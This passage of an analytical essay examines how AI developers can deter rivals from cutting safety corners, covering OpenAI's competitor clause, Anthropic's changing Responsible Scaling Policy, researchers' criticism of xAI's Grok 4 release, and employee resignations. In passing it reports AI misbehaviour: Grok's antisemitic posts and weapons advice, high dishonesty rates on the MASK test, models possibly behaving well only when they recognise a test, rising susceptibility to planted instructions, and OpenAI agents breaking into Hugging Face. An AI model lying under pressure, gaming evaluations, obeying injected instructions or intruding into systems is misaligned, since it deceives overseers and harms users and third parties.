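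A careless rival could also influence OpenAI's release decisions without OpenAI using this clause and making the announcement it requires. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models.

### What the permission is worth as a threat

OpenAI's clause addresses the situation where the first racer creates all the danger and a second adds none. Suppose this is true in the earlier example, and that OpenAI recovers only half of what it would in an all-out race because it must stay more protective than the offender. The offender's commercial payoff then falls from 16 to 12, and OpenAI's rises from 4 to 6.

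At *d* = 3, OpenAI gets 3 by relaxing its safeguards and 1 by keeping them as they were, so the response is believable. The offender earns 13 in the round when it cuts corners and 9 in each later round, compared with 10 for careful work. The prospect of OpenAI's response therefore deters it only if its weight on the next round is at least 0.75. An unrestrained race would reduce the offender's earnings to 5 per round, and a weight of 0.375 would be enough. OpenAI's response is the milder punishment because of the condition that stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level. If *d* is 2 or less, cutting corners earns at least as much as careful work even after OpenAI has responded.

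The payoffs are invented, and nobody has published an estimate of how many customers a developer would win back by weakening its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some indication of the burden of safeguards.

### The clause during the Astra episode

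OpenAI had reason to seek looser safety requirements in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. For example, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security, extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new controls. The announcement does not mention rivals. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI also paused some frontier training.

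OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the competitor clause. The clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used it, but it doesn't show whether rivals' models have influenced ordinary release decisions.

Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, and it is unclear whether the rewrite keeps the clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the company's framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training.

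A second document limits what OpenAI could do with the permission. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI uses a separate text for this, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose rules for deciding which risks are acceptable contain no exception for a rival's carelessness. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to meet its commitments in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

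A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version for its more sensible structure but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its safeguards sections generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs. That vagueness also weakens the competitor clause, since outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had lowered a requirement if they never knew exactly what it was.

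### Anthropic's promise to pause, and the footnote that loosened it

Anthropic started from the opposite principle. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level of danger. In a footnote, it allowed itself to relax a model's classification if, say, the world's defences against biological attack improved, but not because other companies' models were dangerous. Its reason was to avoid a race to the bottom, the same reason OpenAI later gave for its fourth condition.

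This promise did not depend on what ordinary competitors did, and people often describe it as unconditional, but it was not quite absolute. *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that the policy provided for contact with governments in one narrow case, when Anthropic was responding to a bad actor that was scaling up dangerously fast.

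Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the old and new texts, lists a footnote about other developers among the additions. The footnote remained in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025. It covers a developer that passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it might then lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

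Anthropic's provision came six months before OpenAI's clause and was looser. It let Anthropic act on a forecast, while OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already acted. Anthropic also assumed that its own contribution to the risk would be small, but OpenAI has to assess whether its contribution would be. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the offender.

The promise to press for regulation is the part that most resembles a targeted punishment. A legal minimum would burden a careless developer more than one that already exceeded it, and it would make the industry safer. But Anthropic promised to campaign only if it lowered its own safeguards, so the punishment would come with added danger. The threat also depended on a government that might not act, and by February 2026 Anthropic was complaining that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness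 and growth.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept a commitment to pause until 2026. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced this with two lists for each kind of danger. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other sets out what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the second list if its competitors don't.

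In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

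In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But slower studies, including a laboratory trial, had not shown that it was high, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Such ambiguous evidence made a weak case for other companies or governments to act.
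- **Slow politics.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act, and the US federal government had done little.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

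The third reason is the strongest, since a promise that a company cannot fulfil will not influence a rival for long. The collective action argument supports making caution partly conditional on what rivals do, because they can easily exploit a developer known to be careful whatever happens. But every developer can argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone worse, and if they all act on that belief, none of them pauses. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before any competitor had done what it feared, and so gave up some of whatever influence it had to slow competitors by committing to caution, as a firm can in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

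The promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may have had little influence on rivals, because they could never be sure it would last. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its board can approve a change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and the company need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect.

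Some evidence suggests that a company's own standards can lead rivals to raise theirs without any threat. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and some companies later added comparable filters against biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a framework demands much less of a company than stopping work, so these examples are weak evidence of whether rivals would have followed Anthropic into a pause.

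### Three promises about competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the current version. Its first appendix contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Their wording is the same as in February.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
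| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

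The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic would put a model in that category if the company's AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research.

None of the scenarios covers a close competitor that cuts corners. In that case, Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic may still adopt a particular safeguard from another company, and in April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it makes no threats and no specific promises.

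A careless competitor can still affect Anthropic's decisions through what its policy calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models unavoidably pose. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead when risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. This reporting duty replaces the old footnote's promise to lobby the US government. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than the company it compares itself with.

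### Reading the policies as strategies

OpenAI's clause resembles a cautious version of the copycat strategy, in which a player always answers bad conduct with somewhat less bad conduct, except that OpenAI says only that it *could* respond. A company that wanted to deter its rivals would say how it would respond and try to sound committed. OpenAI instead explains why its usual safeguards might become less useful, and most of its conditions make a response less likely or less severe. The clause seems meant to help OpenAI adapt to a more dangerous world, and any deterrent effect looks incidental.

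Anthropic says in the appendix that it aims to help avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom. That suits competitors who want to be careful but fear being the only ones. The second scenario offers them a kind of reward for adopting strong safety measures, because Anthropic will then hold back its most capable models until its own measures are as good. A competitor that cuts corners loses this assurance.

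The promise gives competitors only a small reward for being careful. If Anthropic is already as careful as they are, the promise causes no delay. It also depends on *all* the relevant competitors, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. A developer that doubts a rival's safeguards therefore gains little from the promise by being careful itself.

The first scenario is less of a burden on Anthropic than the original pause, since Anthropic can resume work once its lead is no longer significant. It resembles a result in some race models, where a leader facing a high enough danger does better to slow down whatever the others do. A rival that hurries to catch up will end Anthropic's delay, which gives the rival a modest reason not to hurry. But Anthropic would resume work whether the rival had cut corners or found a better method, so its response does not specifically penalize carelessness.

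### Can anyone see the trigger?

OpenAI has to know whether a rival's model has reached High or Critical capability and whether its safeguards are comparable. Developers publish some of this information in system cards, where they report a model's safety tests and the results. OpenAI's clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, and a model used only internally may have no system card.

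Even complete access might not settle the matter. Anthropic could not establish whether its own models had crossed its biological threshold, and in its first announcement about Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capability. Companies that are unsure about their own models will find it hard to prove anything about a rival's. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

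OpenAI's strict standard of proof protects against the kind of false alarms that start price wars in Green and Porter's cartel model, but it also means that a developer can cut corners for some time, perhaps indefinitely, before OpenAI is entitled to respond. Anthropic's old footnote, by contrast, allowed a quick response to a rival that merely seemed about to cross a threshold, at a greater risk of punishing one that was not. Neither company has defined which safeguards count as comparable or equivalent, so a rival can't work out how far it could weaken its safeguards before provoking a response.

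A company's response to a rival that cuts corners on safety is easier to observe than the corner-cutting itself. OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and an extra analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, although it may withhold sensitive details.

### Whom a permission restrains

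A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival mainly restrains the company that wrote it. All these policies began as voluntary commitments, and OpenAI could have weakened its safeguards after a rival's offence without any such clause. By writing one, it has told the public to expect an announcement, an assessment of the added risk, and evidence that it is still the more careful company. Staff and journalists can hold it to those terms. This is an advantage over a policy that never mentions competitors and that the company quietly rewrites when one of them pulls ahead.

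OpenAI's rule could either discourage a rival from cutting corners or encourage it. The rival may expect to lose part of the advantage it gained. But if OpenAI also relaxes its safeguards somewhat, the rival's own safeguards will look less unusual, and critics will have two companies to blame. A careful third developer that expects OpenAI to relax as soon as someone else does will expect to lose customers to both of them, which makes its own safeguards more expensive to keep.

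## Public criticism of xAI after the release of Grok 4

A developer's staff can also publicly criticise a careless rival, which has little downside for them and makes no model more dangerous. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing Grok 4 without a system card reporting its safety tests.

### The posts, the launch and the rebukes

On Tuesday 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic comments on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline, and Musk explained the next day that Grok had been "too eager to please". Later that day, he and his team presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted that they never mentioned the posts.

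xAI had promised more openness than it delivered. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other developers in committing to disclose what its models could do and to be transparent about how it assessed their risks. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that it had published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to do safety research at OpenAI, posted about Grok on 15 July. He wrote that he hadn't wanted to do so "since I work at a competitor", but that "it's not about competition". He said he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers, but called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He objected mainly that xAI had published no system card or results of tests for dangerous capabilities, which left it unclear whether Grok 4 had received any safety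 training. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* reports that he also complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its new "companion" characters amplified users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He wanted xAI to assess models before release and document the findings, as other leading developers did. He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. He also pointed out that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, which xAI had not documented.

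Neither researcher threatened xAI, and both posted for themselves rather than for their employers. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to a request for comment. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Within days, xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts and changed Grok 4's instructions to stop it from consulting Musk's views, but it left the missing system card for later.

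### What xAI published next

xAI published its first model card and a safety framework on 20 August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4 and five weeks after Barak's post. The results in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) show why outsiders had wanted to see them. On a test of practical virology where human experts score about 22%, Grok 4 scored at least 60%. xAI wrote that it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and that standing instructions to the model had greatly reduced its willingness to answer harmful requests. It gave no dates for these measures, so the card doesn't settle how well protected Grok 4 was in July. One outside tester reported that the model still explained how to make the nerve agent sarin after the card came out, and refused about a week later.

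In the framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Critics considered the MASK limit very weak, because one half is lenient and because a model that tells the truth on MASK might still pursue its own aims in other settings, or behave well only because it recognises a test. xAI also asserted that its security could stop a motivated thief who lacked a government's backing, but offered no evidence.

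A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, which exceeded the framework's limit on lying. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant, but the framework had no exception for either reason.

Disclosure did become routine. xAI reported testing done before release in both xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, went further. xAI had let outside evaluators test an early version of the model, and had run an automated audit that put the model in situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The results were mixed:

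| Behaviour tested | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests in chat | 0% | 0% |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent | 14% | 30% |
| Falls for malicious instructions planted in its work | 2% | 33% |
| Cooperates with misuse when its operator's instructions encourage it | 16% | 32% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |

xAI may not have run the tests under identical conditions for both models, but a rise from 2% to 33% is hard to put down to that alone. In the April card it printed Grok 4's score for lying beside the new, better one. It did not do the same for harmful agent tasks or planted instructions, so a reader had to find the old card to see that those results had worsened. It did acknowledge the problem with operators' instructions, which it described as a side effect of making the model more obedient.

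Other evidence suggests that xAI's safeguards fell short of what its documents described. CNN (2026) reported that by early 2026 the company faced a worldwide backlash because Grok had been able to make nonconsensual sexual images of women and children for weeks. The Decoder relayed a former employee's claim that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI.

The earlier formula for fines suggests why criticism might improve disclosure more easily than safeguards. A missing card is easy to notice, and a developer saves little by not writing one, so even a small loss of reputation may be enough to deter it. Weak safeguards can save a developer much more, and outsiders may never discover them, so the penalty would have to be far larger. Disclosure still has some value without better safeguards, since nobody could have made the comparison in the table if xAI had kept publishing nothing.

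### Other reasons to publish

xAI had reasons to publish that had nothing to do with Barak or Marks. Besides the commitment it made in Seoul, it had released a draft framework about six months earlier and promised an updated version within three months. The August framework was therefore already late when the criticism began.

New laws were also approaching. In July 2025, California's legislature and New York's governor were considering similar bills to require safety reports. The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, and xAI published the card, which mentioned its EU customers, 18 days later. Legislation clearly shaped later versions of the framework. In December, xAI (2025) replaced the August text with one that it said complied with SB 53, the California law due to take effect in January. The new text kept the same two numerical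 limits. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) used terms from the EU's code of practice. But SB 53 cannot have required the cards for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast or Grok 4.1, because xAI published them all before the law took effect.

Customers may have wanted a model card too. xAI was trying to sell its models to the Pentagon and to businesses, and a business that builds a product on Grok 4 takes on some of its risks. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the page offering the model to its cloud customers, warns that Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4 "less aligned" than other models it sold directly, and advises buyers to read xAI's card and run their own tests. Microsoft last updated the page in September, so it shows that a large distributor used the card, but not that anyone had demanded it beforehand. The warning probably mattered more to sales than a researcher's post on X, because buyers would see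 it while choosing a model.

The effect of the rebukes is hardest to separate from that of the scandal over the antisemitic posts, which would have embarrassed xAI and worried its customers even if researchers at rival companies had said nothing.

Internal records could show how much the criticism influenced xAI's decision to publish the model card. If staff began writing the card in the days after the criticism and mentioned the critics in their messages, the critics would deserve much of the credit. They would deserve little if a draft already existed in June or if the company's lawyers had set the date to fit the European rules. Without such records, the best evidence would come from a developer that released a model without a card and faced similar laws and customers but no public criticism.

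OpenAI is a partial comparison because it skipped a card without any comparable scandal. Researchers criticised it in April 2025, a few months before the Grok 4 release, for releasing GPT-4.1 without one. OpenAI maintained that the model didn't need a card (TechCrunch, 2025), but by mid-May it had launched a public hub for safety test results and promised to publish them more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Both companies disclosed more within about five weeks of being criticised. Two cases can't prove much, but they make it plausible that the criticism hastened xAI's card. SB 53 would probably have forced xAI to publish something similar by 2026 anyway.

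### The critics' own record

Barak's position was also awkward because his own employer, OpenAI, had done much the same thing with GPT-4.1 three months before. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro well after unveiling the model.

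Such lapses weaken a rebuke because the offender can reply that its accusers treat the rule as optional. OpenAI had at least given a reason, and Google did eventually publish. But if each developer decides which of its models are important enough for a card, any of them can find a reason to skip one. OpenAI skipped the card for GPT-4.1 even though the model outperformed some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

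Marks answered this objection by acknowledging that "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google's release practices have issues," naming his own employer first. He argued that those companies at least did something to assess safety before release and recorded the results. His further claim that xAI did not was weaker, because critics are harder to answer when they keep to what outsiders can check. He could see that xAI had published nothing, but not whether it had tested anything, and Hendrycks said that it had.

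When an Anthropic researcher calls a competitor reckless, customers may take it as marketing, because Anthropic presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety. The same self-interest makes the threat of criticism credible. As with penance, the punisher gains, so a developer that can win customers by exposing a rival's carelessness has a reason to carry out the threat. But listeners know this, and they have less reason to believe an accusation that a competitor would like to make whether or not it was true.

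Barak's preface suggests he expected this reaction. But if researchers are reluctant, as he was, to criticise competitors for fear of looking self-interested, a developer that cuts corners can expect less criticism than it deserves. People without a competing product don't have this difficulty. Steven Adler, an independent researcher who had led safety teams at OpenAI, made much the same complaint to TechCrunch about unpublished test results.

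### What publicity did to workplace safety

Better evidence about shaming comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects them for hazards and fines violators. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about facilities whose fines exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other companies.

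OSHA is more likely to publicise a facility's violations if the fine is above a cutoff, but facilities fined just over the cutoff are otherwise much like those fined just under it. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so companies could not plan around it. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at the neighbours of the two groups, meaning other facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Going over the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points, and inspectors then found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbours. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection for each press release, a fall of 73% from an average of 2.3.

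The standard error in Johnson's online appendix implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the benefit is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The appendix also reports that violations fell by about 30% among all facilities in the sector within 50 kilometres. The facility that OSHA had named had fewer violations at later inspections, but the improvement became too small to distinguish from chance once Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

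Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. That figure depends heavily on its assumptions, since an earlier draft (Johnson 2017) used the same 73% but gave a minimum of 40. On either figure, a press release takes far less of the regulator's resources than the inspections needed to match it.

Companies improved only where someone could penalise them for bad publicity. In areas with strong unions, a press release led to 1.8 fewer violations at facilities within 10 kilometres, while in areas with weak unions it had no detectable effect. Johnson attributes this to workers using the news to demand safer conditions. Customers can also act on it. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

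AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so they may have the kind of bargaining power that made the difference in Johnson's study. The comparison is otherwise less encouraging, because OSHA had already inspected and fined each facility and did not compete with it, while Barak and Marks were relying on public information about a rival. Neighbouring facilities could also expect inspections, but xAI's competitors faced no equivalent in July 2025. OSHA's inspectors recorded actual hazards, whereas outsiders can mostly see only what an AI developer chooses to publish, so similar pressure might improve little besides the developer's documents.

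The clearest effect in Johnson's study was on companies that OSHA had *not* named, so the rebukes may have done more to discourage OpenAI or Google from skipping another card than to change xAI's own conduct. That would be hard to measure because there are so few developers and the same new laws affect all of them.

### Criticism in 2026

A year after the rebukes, xAI published the kind of safety document its critics had wanted, but used it to advertise the model. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes its primary purpose as detailing what the model can do. In it, xAI said that it never silently switched users to a weaker model and did not restrict any legitimate use. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, it listed Grok 4.5 at 80.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0%, with a note that Anthropic's models had refused to do the tasks. The card does include safety results, such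 as a 0.73% rate of complying with forbidden requests under attack. But xAI was also encouraging customers to count a competitor's caution against it, much as Barak and Marks had encouraged them to do with xAI's secrecy.

Some of the most prominent criticism by AI developers' staff in 2026 targeted the whole industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In September, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

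Statements like these are hard to dismiss as marketing because the speakers accuse their own employers along with everyone else. Some politicians have taken up the petitioners' concerns. But criticizing every developer at once gives customers no reason to leave the most careless one, so it does little to punish cutting corners.

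## Employees who leave, or refuse to join, a careless developer

Researchers can punish a careless developer by quitting or refusing to join. Few people know how to train the most capable AI models, and Fortune (2024) reported pay packages of up to $10 million for experienced researchers and engineers. A developer that loses such people, or fails to recruit them, may fall behind even if every rival keeps its safeguards.

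Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He claims that after a few candidates have done this, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

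A company that loses a candidate usually has to guess whether the reason was pay, colleagues or something else. A candidate who says they declined because the company lacks a particular safety practice tells it what to change. The threat to decline is also credible, because a recruit who prefers Anthropic gives up nothing by turning the other company down. If that company adopts the practice, the penalty ends, because later candidates no longer have this reason to refuse.

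The evidence for the claim is thin. Amodei names no practice and no company, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. He also has a commercial reason to believe that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts talent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. Amodei makes his request after the candidate has accepted, when there is less need to flatter, but someone who praised the practice at interview is unlikely to take it back soon afterwards. Exaggerated praise would still push rivals towards better practice for a while, but the effect would fade once they adopted the practice and found that hiring was no easier.

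Figures on staff movements are consistent with Amodei's account but don't confirm it. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But SignalFire's figures don't show why anyone moved, and Anthropic was growing fast at the time and its shares were gaining value.

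### November 2023 at OpenAI

The clearest example of employees' power over a developer had little to do with safety. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. The following Monday, employees published a letter demanding that every director resign and that the company reinstate both men. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would run. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four remaining directors left the board.

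Investors and Microsoft were also pressing for Altman's return, so the staff were not solely responsible for it. But a company with no staff would have been worth very little, and the board gave in less than two days after the letter appeared.

Three things made the threat unusually believable. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, which removed most of the financial risk of leaving. Signing was also safer than resigning alone, since the board could hardly retaliate against nine employees in ten. And the signatories had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI had been arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion.

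The employees aimed their threat at a board whose formal duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and they forced out directors who had tried to restrain the chief executive. They were not punishing corner-cutting. If a developer's shares rise because it cuts corners, the financial interest that united the staff in 2023 will discourage employees from making a similar threat over safety.

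### What resignations over safety have changed

The most consequential departure came earlier, around the end of 2020, when Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI lost several people who had built its GPT-3 language model, but it released ChatGPT less than two years later, so the loss cannot have slowed it for long. The founding of Anthropic had a larger effect. The company published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, parts of which other developers copied, and became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

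In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved their team and moved its members to other groups. Later that month it created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its first members. The committee may have been partly a response to the criticism, but OpenAI had also just begun training a new model.

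Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI to do much the same job. Fortune took this as a sign that a commitment to safety might increasingly help companies compete for talent. Sutskever founded another developer, Safe Superintelligence.

Two more researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*, Scripps News). Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, warned that the world was "in peril" from AI and several other crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Neither departure had a visible effect on safety policy, and later that month Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause.

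Jacob Coxon had more influence. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires most of its abilities, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he had been for only four months. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his note in September. In it, Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives". A week later, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described an industry that was increasingly alarmed and struggling to turn warnings into action.

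Researchers who quit in calmer years with warnings like Coxon's reached few people outside the field. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that Coxon's message spread because events earlier in the year had already made the public uneasy. He mentions the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

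In the same month, Amodei called for a slowdown and committed Anthropic to working with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Coxon's resignation may have contributed, but more than 1,100 AI employees had already petitioned for a slower pace in July. His resignation also worked mainly as publicity. Anthropic lost one researcher, and because Coxon accused both of his former employers, his resignation gave other researchers no reason to prefer one to the other.

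None of these resignations came with a demand the company could have met to prevent it. The staff at OpenAI in 2023 said what they wanted and never had to leave. By resigning first, Sharma and Coxon gave up most of their bargaining power. A developer might still become more careful to avoid further departures, but it has to guess how many there will be and what would stop them.

### Who leaves, and where they go

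How much a departure hurts a careless developer, and whether it adds to the danger, depends on the researcher's job and destination.

| Who leaves | If they join a rival | If they leave the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who makes models more capable | The offender slows down and the rival speeds up | The offender slows down |
| A safety researcher | The offender becomes less careful and the rival more careful | The offender becomes less careful, though the researcher may check or criticise it from outside |

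Losing a pretraining specialist like Coxon will hurt a developer that wants to go faster more than losing a safety researcher, whose objections may have been delaying its releases. Yet safety researchers are presumably more likely to quit over safety. The people most willing to leave may therefore be those whose departure hurts the developer least, and once they go, it has fewer cautious employees. A commenter on the forum discussion *Unions for AI safety?* adds that hiring teams may start to screen out safety-minded applicants if they come to expect such people to slow the company down.

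Departures to a rival can also speed up the race. If the danger depends on the most capable model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, an engineer who moves from the leading company to a slower one reduces the danger, and one who moves the other way increases it. Rewarding a careful developer with talented recruits may therefore increase the danger, because that developer may already be in the lead. Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence over other companies' standards, but accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that better practice at other companies is worth the extra speed.

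When employees who leave start their own company, as some did in 2021 and 2024, they add a competitor, which makes the race riskier in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The new company may be more careful than the one its founders left, but it needs investors and powerful models, and its rivals will respond to both.

Staff have an advantage over other punishers because they can see corner-cutting from the inside. In the earlier formula for fines, with *d* = 5 and a weight of 0.9 on the next round, a penalty had to reach 2.22 to deter a developer that expected to be caught half the time. If employees notice nine offences in ten and respond to each, a penalty of 1.23 is enough. Recruits lack this inside view and must judge a company by its reputation and published documents, so their choices reward visible practices more reliably than careful internal work.

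### What leaving costs the employee

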